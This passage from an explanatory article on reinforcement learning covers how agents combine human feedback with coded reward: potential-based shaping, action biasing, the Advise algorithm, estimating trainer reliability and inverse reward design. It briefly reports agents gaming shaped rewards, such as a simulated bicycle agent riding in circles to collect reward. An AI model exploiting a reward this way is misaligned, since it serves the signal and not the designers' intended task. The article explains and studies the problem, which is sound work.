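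The net reward from a round trip is negative when β is below 0.4, so going back and forth is discouraged, as it should be. Above 0.4, each round trip adds reward. With β = 1 the gain is 0.3, and without discounting the agent does best by never finishing, which is the positive circuits problem again.

Discounting helps only if it is fairly strong. Take β = 1 and an agent one step from the goal, with no extra reward for arriving. Finishing earns 0.9. Going back and forth forever is worth

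(−0.6 + 0.9γ) / (1 − γ²),

which is about 1.1 when γ = 0.9 and 0.33 when γ = 0.8. Even at 0.9, then, the agent does better by turning back.

Fading can also fail if the weight falls only when an episode ends. If β starts at 1 and falls by 2% after each episode, the agent must finish 46 episodes before β drops below 0.4. An agent that has learned to go in circles may never finish its current episode, in which case β stops falling. Limiting the length of episodes or reducing β after every step would avoid this.

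The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture by Klassen (2016), cites an experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in which an agent had to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

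With action biasing, the same generous feedback leads the agent straight to the goal instead of making it shuttle back and forth. At every point on the line, Ĥ is higher for stepping forward than for stepping back, so the agent steps forward. The praise never accumulates in its Q values, which reflect only the penalty of 0.1 per step.

Action biasing can still delay learning if the trainer is wrong and β is large, because the agent will keep choosing the wrong action. Sarsa(λ) also estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including the choices that Ĥ has biased, so a poor trainer can affect Q indirectly for as long as the bias lasts.

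### A bonus that cancels

A designer can add terms to the reward without creating profitable loops. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a certain form of bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), any number meant to express how promising the state is, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

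F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. Applied to the loop without discounting, it works as follows. Let the starting position have potential 0 and the position one step ahead have potential β. Stepping forward earns a bonus of β − 0 and stepping back earns 0 − β. The round trip then costs

(−0.1 + β) + (−0.1 − β) = −0.2,

whatever β is. A longer loop also nets nothing from the bonus, because the agent gains and loses each potential once. The generous trainer broke this pattern by taking back only half of what a forward step had earned.

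The proof for longer tasks needs only a little algebra, which Klassen sets out. The best achievable action values Q* satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over next actions. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

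This equation has the same form as the original, with the bonus added to the reward and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values with the bonus are therefore the original ones minus Φ(s). In the Mountain Car example, a potential of −100 at the bottom of the valley would change the values from −110 and −125 to −10 and −25. Backing away is still best because the potential shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

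If γ is 1, the theorem also requires the final state to have potential 0 and every policy to reach it eventually. Knox and Stone point out that Mountain Car doesn't meet the last condition, because the car can rock in the valley forever.

If the potential Φ(s) equalled the best return achievable from s, then in a predictable environment the best action would always earn a total immediate reward of 0 and any worse action would earn less, so the agent would not need to look ahead. A designer who knew those values would have little need for the agent to learn, but an approximation can help. For a grid in which 80% of attempted moves succeed, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, to estimate the best return.

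### Why the potential had little effect in 2010

In the eighth method of the 2010 experiment, Knox and Stone tried to turn human feedback into a potential. They set a state's potential to the highest value of Ĥ among its actions and rewarded the agent for increases in potential. This method influenced learning the least of the eight.

A potential function assigns a value to each state, but the trainers mostly judged actions. Suppose a trainer gives +1 to the best action in every state and −0.5 to the others. The highest Ĥ is then 1 in every state, both at the bottom of the valley and near the goal. Without discounting, the change in potential is always zero, so the signal contains none of the trainer's knowledge. Real feedback varies more than this, but Knox and Stone also conclude that their trainers' signals mainly ranked the actions within a state. They add that the trainers may have adapted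 to TAMER, which does not use information about how promising a state is.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as it would without the bonus if the potential Φ(s) were added to its initial Q values. The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it can't directly favour the action the trainer prefers. It can only make some states look better than others, and the agent must still learn how to reach them.

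The equivalence also means that a potential can be too low or too high, just like any starting value. According to Wiewiora, an agent that starts with values below the true ones may take exponentially long to find the goal. The success of pessimistic starts in the 2010 experiment is consistent with this, because the agent there had help finding the goal.

Q augmentation avoids the loss of information by using what amounts to a potential for each pair of state and action. If the agent puts Q + βĤ in place of Q in the Sarsa correction, the error becomes

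[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] + β[γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)].

The second part is again a discounted change. In the back-and-forth example it alternates between −1.5β and +1.5β when γ is 1, so the trainer's contributions cancel over the loop. For an agent that stores each Q value separately, this is the same as starting with βĤ added to Q and then learning as usual, which is why Q augmentation can work without a fading weight. Knox and Stone note a closely related equivalence with look-ahead advice, but it too holds only for a finite number of states and actions, and their own agents generalised between states.

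### Later tests with deep networks

The 2010 and 2012 experiments used simple linear models of Q. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) extended action biasing to neural networks. One network estimates Q from the coded reward, as in the standard deep Q-network (DQN), and another predicts the trainer's feedback. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on feedback shrinks at every step.

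They compared the action-biasing agent with DQN alone, Deep TAMER, and a DQN that added feedback to the coded reward. The tasks were an 8-by-8 maze and a game in which a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger. A program simulated the human trainer. It gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise, but it reacted up to two steps late, sometimes failed to respond, and eventually stopped giving feedback. Over 30 runs, the action-biasing agent learned faster than all three alternatives and performed better at the end.

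This supports the older ranking. Reward shaping did worse even though the simulated trainer's praise and criticism were equal in size, which kept the agent from earning reward by going back and forth. Delay may account for part of the difference, because Arakawa and colleagues found that late feedback could harm an algorithm that treated it as immediate.

In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz tested how DQN-TAMER performs when the trainer makes mistakes. The task was to move a simulated two-jointed arm to a target, and a program labelled one action in ten as good or bad for the first 10,000 steps. The table gives DQN-TAMER's total performance during training relative to DQN without feedback.

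| Share of labels that were correct | Best of ten settings | Average over 100 random settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% better | 5% better (not significant) |
| 75% | 1% better (not significant) | 1% better (not significant) |
| 60% | 11% better | 6% worse |

The right-hand column is closer to what most users would get, since few would train an agent ten times over to find the best settings. With unreliable labels and no tuning, the agent did worse with feedback than without it, even though the feedback affected only the choice of action. The middle column is harder to interpret because labels with more errors helped more. This is odd and may be partly due to chance, as there were only ten settings and ten runs of each. Wei and colleagues did not include reward shaping, so their results limit the case for action biasing without changing its place in the ranking. Their own method, which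 builds on an algorithm called Advise, takes the error rate into account.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had raised a similar doubt in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, suggesting that guiding actions may be the more efficient approach only when the person makes few errors and has enough influence on the agent. Their agent learns which of the four methods to use. It runs one method for an episode, records the coded reward it collects, and updates the weights of all four, with larger updates for methods that would probably have made the same choices. They report that this worked well compared with any single method on small versions of Pac-Man and cart pole, both with simulated trainers and with people.

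However, their simulations don't compare the four methods on equal terms, because only the method that modifies Q values had access to the simulated trainer's actual Q values. The others learned only which action was best. Tests with people were also slow. Even on a 5-by-5 Pac-Man board, a single run took an hour and a half on average, and by default participants gave guidance on only 1% of the steps.

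More recent work supports the ranking mainly through its choice of methods and its arguments. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses human advice to steer exploration and leaves the reward unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central theoretical contribution of interactive shaping research as the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward. Neither is a large comparison of all four methods with deep networks and human trainers, which would be needed to confirm the 2012 ranking for current systems.

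Researchers also still add human feedback to the reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on the coded reward plus a weighted human reward, the same sum as in reward shaping. Here, though, the added term is meant to change which policy is optimal, so that the final policy is closer to what people prefer. Under the first stance that would be a fault, but in this case the coded reward alone does not define the task.

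## How can an agent set the weight of feedback by its reliability?

Reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing all need a weight β, which determines how much the trainer's model counts. The weight should be larger for a careful trainer than for a careless one, and it should shrink for any trainer once the agent has enough experience of its own. A single value fixed in advance cannot adjust for the trainer's care or the agent's experience.

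On Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used weights (β) of up to about 100 for action biasing, with trainer models whose values mostly lay between −2 and 2. At β = 100, a difference of 1 between two predicted judgements outweighs a difference of 99 steps in the agent's own estimates. If β stayed at 100, the trainer would in effect choose the actions forever. A weight that fades after each episode avoids this, but it shrinks at the same pace whether the trainer has sent two signals or a thousand. It is also as small in a situation the agent has never seen as in one it knows well.

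### Following recent training

In 2012, Knox and Stone wanted trainers to be able to step in at any point while the agent was learning from the coded reward. They let β rise in situations where someone had recently trained the agent:

β = c(e·f) / ‖f‖₁.

Here f lists the features of the current situation, each scaled between 0 and 1, and ‖f‖₁ is their sum. The list e holds a *trace* for each feature, a number that reflects how recently the trainer was active while that feature was present. During training, each trace grows at every step by 0.2 times its feature, up to a maximum of 1. At other times, the traces shrink by a constant factor at every step. The product e·f is the sum of each trace times its feature, so β always lies between 0 and c.

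Suppose the features are (0.9, 0.1) at the bottom of the valley and (0.1, 0.9) near the goal. Six steps of training at the bottom bring the traces to 1 and 0.12. The weight is then 0.91c at the bottom but 0.21c near the goal, where the trainer has not yet judged anything. If the trainer leaves and the traces halve, both weights halve.

Knox and Stone tested the rule with action biasing and control sharing on Mountain Car and cart pole. Training began either at the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of learning from the coded reward alone. One of the researchers trained the agent, and each condition had only three runs because every run needed a live training session of roughly 8 to 15 minutes. Both methods tended to beat Sarsa(λ). The agent collected almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ) even in the condition with the smallest gap, but three runs are too few to show statistical significance.

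The rule sets β based on where and when someone trained the agent, regardless of how good the training was, so a careless trainer who has just been active gets the same β as an expert. Knox and Stone did not try to derive a correct weight, because they doubted anyone could do so without brittle assumptions about the human.

### Measuring agreement

An agent can also check the trainer's advice against what it has learned from the coded reward. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, proposed a weight based on how often the two agree. The agent keeps its N best policies learned from the coded reward, records how well each performs (pᵢ), and counts how often each picks the same action as a policy based on the human feedback (mᵢ). The weight is the average agreement, with better policies counting for more:

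w = Σ pᵢmᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

*Incorporating Human And Environmental Feedback For Robust Performance In Agent Domains* (Aerolla, 2011), a thesis from the same project, calls the weight a "trust factor" and defines pᵢ as the number of lines a Tetris policy clears. Suppose an agent has two policies that clear 300 and 100 lines, and the trainer agrees with them 80% and 40% of the time. Then w = (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7. After each game, the agent updates w with the latest agreement rate.

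Four non-experts gave feedback about twice per game on average. In Tetris, agents with this weight cleared significantly more lines than agents with a fading weight or no feedback. In a simulated soccer task, three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The participants deliberately made one in ten of their signals wrong in this task, and the agents still did better with feedback than without it. Sridharan notes that the results may depend on the abilities of the four participants.

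Agreement is a poor measure of reliability while the agent is still bad at the task. In a choice between two actions, let q be the probability that the agent picks the better one and C the probability that the trainer does. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

qC + (1 − q)(1 − C).

When q is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever C is, so an expert gets the same weight as someone who is always wrong. When q is 0.9, a perfect trainer agrees with the agent 90% of the time and an 80% reliable one 74% of the time. The measure starts to separate good trainers from bad ones only when the agent needs them less. It also reduces a trainer's weight for correcting the agent's mistakes.

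### Feedback as evidence about the best action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) presents *Advise*, an algorithm that assumes the trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong" and that each label agrees with the best action with probability C, the *feedback consistency*. Knox and Stone had avoided this kind of assumption about the human, but it lets the agent calculate how much the labels should count.

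Suppose the trainer has labelled backing away "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If backing away is the best action, these labels have probability Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it isn't, they have probability (1 − C)ʳCʷ. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(best) = Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ / [Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ + (1 − C)ʳCʷ].

Dividing the top and bottom by [C(1 − C)]ʷ leaves

P(best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ],

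where Δ = r − w. With C = 0.8, a Δ of 1 gives 0.8, a Δ of 2 gives 0.94 and a Δ of 3 gives 0.98.

Griffith and colleagues add the assumption that each state has only one best action, so a label that favours one action also counts against the others. The feedback policy becomes

π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent multiplies this by π_R, the policy it has learned from the coded reward, and rescales again:

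π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a).

Multiplying is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if their errors are independent given the best action.

Suppose an agent's experience in some state favours pushing ahead, with π_R = 0.3 for backing away and 0.7 for pushing ahead. The trainer has labelled backing away "right" twice and has not judged pushing ahead. With C = 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 and 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028, so the two labels overrule the agent's experience and it backs away with probability 0.192/0.220, or 0.87. With C = 0.55, the products are 0.3 × 0.55² = 0.091 and 0.7 × 0.45² = 0.142, so the same labels raise the probability of backing away only from 0.3 to 0.39.

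With two actions, each extra "right" label multiplies the odds in favour of an action by C/(1 − C), where C is the probability that the trainer's label is correct. That factor is 4 for C = 0.8, about 1.2 for C = 0.55 and exactly 1 for C = 0.5. Because these factors multiply, one label from a trainer who is right 80% of the time shifts the odds about as much as seven labels from a trainer who is right 55% of the time.

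The influence of feedback also shrinks without a schedule. Griffith and colleagues used *Bayesian Q-learning*, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q. The agent draws samples from these ranges and counts how often each action is best, which gives π_R. The ranges narrow as the agent gains experience. Once the agent is 99.9% sure that pushing ahead is better, the two labels at C = 0.8 raise the probability of backing away to only 1.6%.

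This works only if π_R reflects how much evidence the agent has. Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too soon, so Griffith and colleagues adjusted its exploration by hand. Some later experiments used ordinary Q-learning, with each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/1.5). A 10-point difference in Q then makes one action nearly 800 times as likely as another, however few times the agent has tried them. Outweighing that difference would take five net labels at C = 0.8.

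### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in two small games. Pac-Man had a 5-by-5 grid with two food pellets and a ghost, and Frogger had a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program simulated the trainer, using a list of best actions that a person wrote. They varied C and the probability L that the trainer comments on a given action.

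The table shows total reward over 300 games compared with Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Zero means feedback made no difference.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Perfect (L = 1, C = 1) | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
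| Often wrong (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| Often wrong (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

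Advise had the highest average in six of the eight cases, although some gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. It never did noticeably worse than learning without feedback, whereas control sharing did noticeably worse in three cases and far worse in one.

The comparison favours Advise, which received the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings that the experimenters had tuned for perfect feedback. When the experimenters tried different settings for action biasing, large rewards for praise worked well with moderate feedback, but in Pac-Man with C = 0.55 the best value was zero, which means ignoring the trainer. A designer could therefore avoid the worst losses with action biasing too, but would need to know how reliable the trainer was to tune it.

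In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning, while the other three methods had almost no effect with their old settings. The weight they gave feedback grew with each label and then faded at a fixed rate, but a larger game takes longer to learn. Advise's parameter C describes the trainer, so it doesn't need to change with the game.

Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong estimates of C when its true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as without feedback. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value in both games. Griffith and colleagues recommend overestimating C slightly, but warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. An agent that assumes the trainer is always right may abandon a good action after one mistaken "wrong". If it never tries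 the action again, the trainer cannot correct the label.

### Twenty-six human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers. Each played Pac-Man for five minutes, then judged moves in recorded games by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agents later learned from these labels and the coded reward. The researchers set C to 0.7 for everyone and did not measure each person's reliability.

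| Source of labels | Average score, one board | Average score, another board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People were better teachers than the simulated trainer, which the researchers had not expected. The simulated trainer judged moves against one strategy that always won and often marked other winning moves as wrong, while people could approve of several good strategies.

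The formula allowed for this because Cederborg and colleagues calculated P(best) separately for each action and did not assume that only one could be good. In the earlier example with C = 0.8, two approvals for backing away would leave P(best) for pushing ahead at 0.5, because nobody has judged it. The agent would then back away with probability 0.45 instead of 0.87.

The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Counting silence as approval improved the agents' scores, even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would treat silence as criticism. This may be weak evidence of what people meant by silence, because the recorded moves were much better than random ones and labelling all of them "good" also helped.

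The experiment shows that labels from ordinary people can work with a rough guess at C. But the researchers did not test any other way of combining feedback with the coded reward, so the experiment is not evidence that Advise handles human feedback better than action biasing does.

### Estimating C while learning

Δ alone doesn't show how reliable the trainer is. Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give the same Δ as 102 "right" and 100 "wrong", but a trainer who gave the second set is probably guessing. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) therefore estimates C from the labels using *expectation-maximisation*, a method that alternates between two calculations.

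1. Using the current estimate of C, the labels and π_R, the agent calculates the probability P that the labelled action is the best one.
2. It updates C to the share of labels that were probably correct, C = [P × r + (1 − P) × w] / (r + w).

Suppose the trainer has labelled backing away "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, and π_R is 0.7 for backing away and 0.3 for pushing ahead. The agent starts with C = 0.5, at which labels carry no information, so P is 0.7. C then becomes (5.6 + 0.6)/10 = 0.62. In the second round, P rises to 0.98 and C to 0.79, and in the third, C reaches 0.80.

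If π_R had been 0.3 for backing away, the same ten labels would have led to estimates of 0.38, 0.21 and 0.20. The agent would have concluded that the trainer was wrong 80% of the time and treated the praise as a reason not to back away. The labels fit either conclusion equally well, so the agent has to choose between them using its own experience, which may be misleading early in training. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the estimates over the situations the agent visits, with more weight on those with many labels and larger Q values. They also keep updating C so that later experience can correct early errors.

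In their Pac-Man experiment, eight simulated trainers had values of C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each commented on a fifth of the actions. The estimates of C all converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than both an agent without feedback and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. With a single trainer, wrongly assuming C = 0.8 severely harmed performance. Griffith and colleagues had found that a high estimate did no harm, but their trainer was right 80% of the time.

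### Several trainers, including hostile ones

Yamagata and colleagues combine several trainers by multiplying their feedback policies together. With two actions, a favourable label multiplies the odds that an action is best by its trainer's C/(1 − C), and an unfavourable one divides them by that factor. Suppose the agent starts with even odds, then one trainer with C = 0.9 calls an action right and two trainers with C = 0.6 call it wrong. The odds in its favour become 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so the action is best with probability 0.8, even though a majority vote would have rejected it.

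A trainer with C = 0.2 is as useful as one with C = 0.8 once the agent knows the value, because the agent can reverse the labels. In the experiment, such pairs of trainers produced very similar results. An *adversarial* trainer, who misleads the agent on purpose, is therefore harmless as long as the deception is consistent. A trainer who earned the agent's trust with honest labels and then began to lie could still do damage. Yamagata and colleagues gave older evidence about a trainer less weight, which would limit how long such damage lasts, but they did not test a trainer who changes tactics.

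Other systems use the reliability estimate differently. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) gives each trainer a trust score between 0 and 1, pools their labels, and turns the result into a reward for the agent. This brings back the difficulties of using human feedback as reward, even if the pooled labels are more accurate.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons, where there is no coded reward to check people against. It multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value αₖ for each expert k, so the probability that expert k prefers A to B becomes σ(αₖ[r(A) − r(B)]). The method learns αₖ along with the reward model, and αₖ becomes positive for a reliable expert, close to zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. But reversing the sign of every α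 and every reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The method therefore has to assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones, whereas an agent with a coded reward can in principle recognise a single trainer who is usually wrong.

### Asking better questions and covering new states

Advise also needs a lot of feedback to make much difference. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) lets the agent choose what to ask. After each episode, the agent requests labels only for the actions it is least sure about. To judge this, it assumes that the uncertainty in each Q estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tries.

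Suppose two actions have estimated values of 10 and 8, and a single try has a standard deviation of 4. After four tries of each, the probability that the first action is better is about 76%. After a hundred tries of each, it is over 99.9%, so a label would add little. The agent also keeps a distribution for each trainer's C instead of a single estimate, which guards against trusting a trainer after only a few labels. In preliminary results, all with simulated trainers, choosing questions this way sped up learning in most of the tasks, which included Pac-Man and controlling the blood glucose of simulated diabetes patients.

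Counting labels doesn't work at all when the agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, as with a robot arm. Wei and colleagues, whose tests of DQN-TAMER showed how unreliable labels can harm an agent, trained a neural network to predict whether an action is best and built C into its training. If the network gives an action probability y and the label is "right", the loss is

−ln[Cy + (1 − C)(1 − y)].

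With C = 0.8, the loss cannot exceed −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, even if the network gives the action zero probability of being right. In the usual version, where C = 1, one mistaken label can produce an unlimited loss and distort the network badly.

Averaged over 100 random settings, this method beat learning without feedback by 16% when all the labels were correct. It did 4% better when 75% were correct and 2% worse when 60% were, but neither difference was statistically significant. The averages for DQN-TAMER were lower in all three cases. The method again received the true value of C, but Wei and colleagues still made the influence of feedback fade over time, because the network might learn the trainer's errors along with the correct labels. They therefore still had to choose a rate of decay.

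### When errors repeat or cluster

Advise treats every label as independent evidence, though Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. If a trainer is right about 80% of the situations in a task and always repeats the same verdict in each, five approvals of an action carry no more information than one. With two actions to choose from, the probability that the approved action is best stays at 0.8. Advise instead multiplies the odds by 4 for each approval and arrives at 1,024 to 1. If the trainer is wrong, the agent needs a great deal of its own experience to overcome those odds.

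Griffith and colleagues argue that, with enough feedback and any C other than 0.5, the agent will eventually identify the best action for certain. This holds only if the errors in the feedback are independent. One simple precaution is to count each person's verdict on a given action once, however often they repeat it. Asking more people helps if they have different misconceptions, but not if they all learned the game from the same bad guide.

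The feedback and the agent's own experience may not be independent either. If a trainer watches the score and approves whenever it goes up, the labels repeat evidence that π_R already contains, and multiplying π_R by the feedback policy counts that evidence twice.

Using one value of C for all states causes a different error. Imagine a trainer who is right 95% of the time in familiar situations, which make up four fifths of the task, and 20% of the time in the rest. The average is 0.8, so every "right" multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 4. The factor should be 19 in familiar situations and 0.25 in unfamiliar ones, so in unfamiliar situations the agent moves towards the wrong action. People probably vary in this way. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that feedback can depend on what a person knows about the domain and on what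 they know at that moment in training.

Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which they had not yet tried. Separate estimates require more labels. Even if the agent knew which labels were correct, 100 labels from a trainer with C = 0.8 would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.04. The same labels split evenly among ten groups would give a standard error of about 0.13 in each group, too large to distinguish a good trainer from a mediocre one. A designer could start with a single C and divide the states only as labels accumulate.

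C also measures reliability against the coded reward. In the Mountain Car example where the quickest route ends with the car hitting a barrier, a trainer who objects to that route every time would seem to be wrong. Enough of these objections could bring the estimate of C below 0.5, and the agent would begin to treat "wrong" as encouragement. Yamagata and colleagues recommend checking the reward function as well as the trainer when a trainer's estimated reliability is low.

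## What if the coded reward is only an approximation?

Advise treats a disagreement between the trainer and the coded reward as the trainer's error. If the coded reward only approximates the true objective, it may be the one that is wrong. The weight on each signal then depends on how wrong each is likely to be.

### Trading bias against noise

Suppose an agent has to estimate a single number, such as how good a particular action is. The code gives a value that is off by a fixed bias b. In addition, n people rate the action, and each rating is right on average but has random error with standard deviation σ. If the agent gives weight w to the average rating and 1 − w to the code, the expected squared error is

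(1 − w)²b² + w²σ²/n,

which is smallest when

w = b² / (b² + σ²/n).

The table shows the result for b = 0.5 and σ = 2. The code alone always has a squared error of 0.25.

| Number of ratings | Best weight on the ratings | Error with ratings alone | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |

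The coded reward is as informative as σ²/b² human ratings, which is 16 here. With 16 human ratings, the two sources should get equal weight, and with 400, the coded reward hardly matters. If b were 2, the coded reward would be only as informative as one rating.

If the bias b were known exactly, the agent could subtract it. Usually, at most the bias's typical size is known, and the agent can estimate that from actions that people have rated. The average squared gap between the coded reward and the mean of n ratings is about b² + σ²/n, and the spread of ratings for the same action gives σ.

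This fails if the raters share a bias, because comparing the two sources shows how far apart they are but not which one is wrong. Suppose the code is right and everybody rates the action 0.5 too high. The gap looks the same as if the code were 0.5 too low, so with 64 ratings the agent would put a weight of 0.8 on the ratings and introduce an error of 0.4. If the code and the raters were both 0.5 too high, there would be no gap, and the agent would not detect the error.

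The calculation also treats one value in isolation. A reward function assigns values to thousands of situations, and it's usually more accurate for the ones the designer thought about.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, assumes that a designer tends to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in the training environment. The designer may have tested it there and adjusted it until the behaviour looked right. The function is therefore evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but it gives little evidence of what they want in situations the environment did not contain.

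Formally, the probability that the designer writes a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(k × true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

where k measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a robot can reach its target by a dirt path in six steps or across the grass in four, and each step gives a reward of −1. The designer writes a function that sends it along the path. If crossing the grass does 6 points of damage, the true returns are −6 for the path and −10 for the grass. If the grass doesn't matter, they are −6 and −4. With k = 1 and only these two routes available, a designer who cares about the grass picks the path with probability σ(4), or 0.98, where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula. A designer who doesn't care picks it with probability σ(−2), or 0.12.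 If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the robot's estimate of the probability that the grass matters should rise from 50% to 89%, or to 77% if k = 0.5.

Now the robot encounters lava, which was absent from the training environment. In training, a true reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the designer would have been equally likely to write this function in either case. The function therefore provides no evidence about whether the true reward penalises lava, even if it gives lava a weight of exactly zero.

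The robot still has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. If its plausible weights for lava are +5, 0 and −5, the average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive straight across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it sample plausible reward functions and plan for the worst one, which leads it around the lava. Taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it over the whole route.

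"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in small grid worlds. In one, the test map was 5% lava, and the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed on lava, which one of them registered as the target. In the two hardest versions, the designer had no feature for lava, and the robot received only 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. This advantage was harder to obtain when the proxy depended on a classifier that labeled every cell as one of the three familiar terrain types.

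The experiments simulated the designer, and the method assumes that the designer's errors have no systematic bias. It also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the agent must know which functions the designer could have written and how it would have behaved under each. Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including valuable things such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to matter more.

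More environments can supply the missing evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot looks for a true reward that would explain all of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) supports this approach by proving that two sources of evidence narrow down the reward further than either does alone if each resolves an ambiguity the other leaves. However, most kinds of data from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguities.

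### When two reward functions conflict

The usual way to combine two sources is to multiply their likelihoods, as Advise does. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what happens when one source rests on a faulty assumption. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but has nearly always eaten cake. Learning from her words gives a high probability that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives a high probability that she prefers cake.

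Suppose the first method gives cake a reward of 0, the second gives it 3, and the agent assumes that each is off by random noise with standard deviation 1. Multiplying the likelihoods gives an estimate of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both original values are more than two standard deviations from this estimate, so the agent is fairly sure that both are wrong. It would be exactly as sure of 1.5 if both methods had given that number, even though the disagreement should make it less certain.

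Adding the two rewards has a similar drawback. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant books one of four flights for Alice, who has asked for the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones. The reward function based on her request counts an hour as nine times as bad as a dollar, and the one based on her past purchases does the reverse.

| Flight | Reward from her request | Reward from her past choices | Average |
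|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

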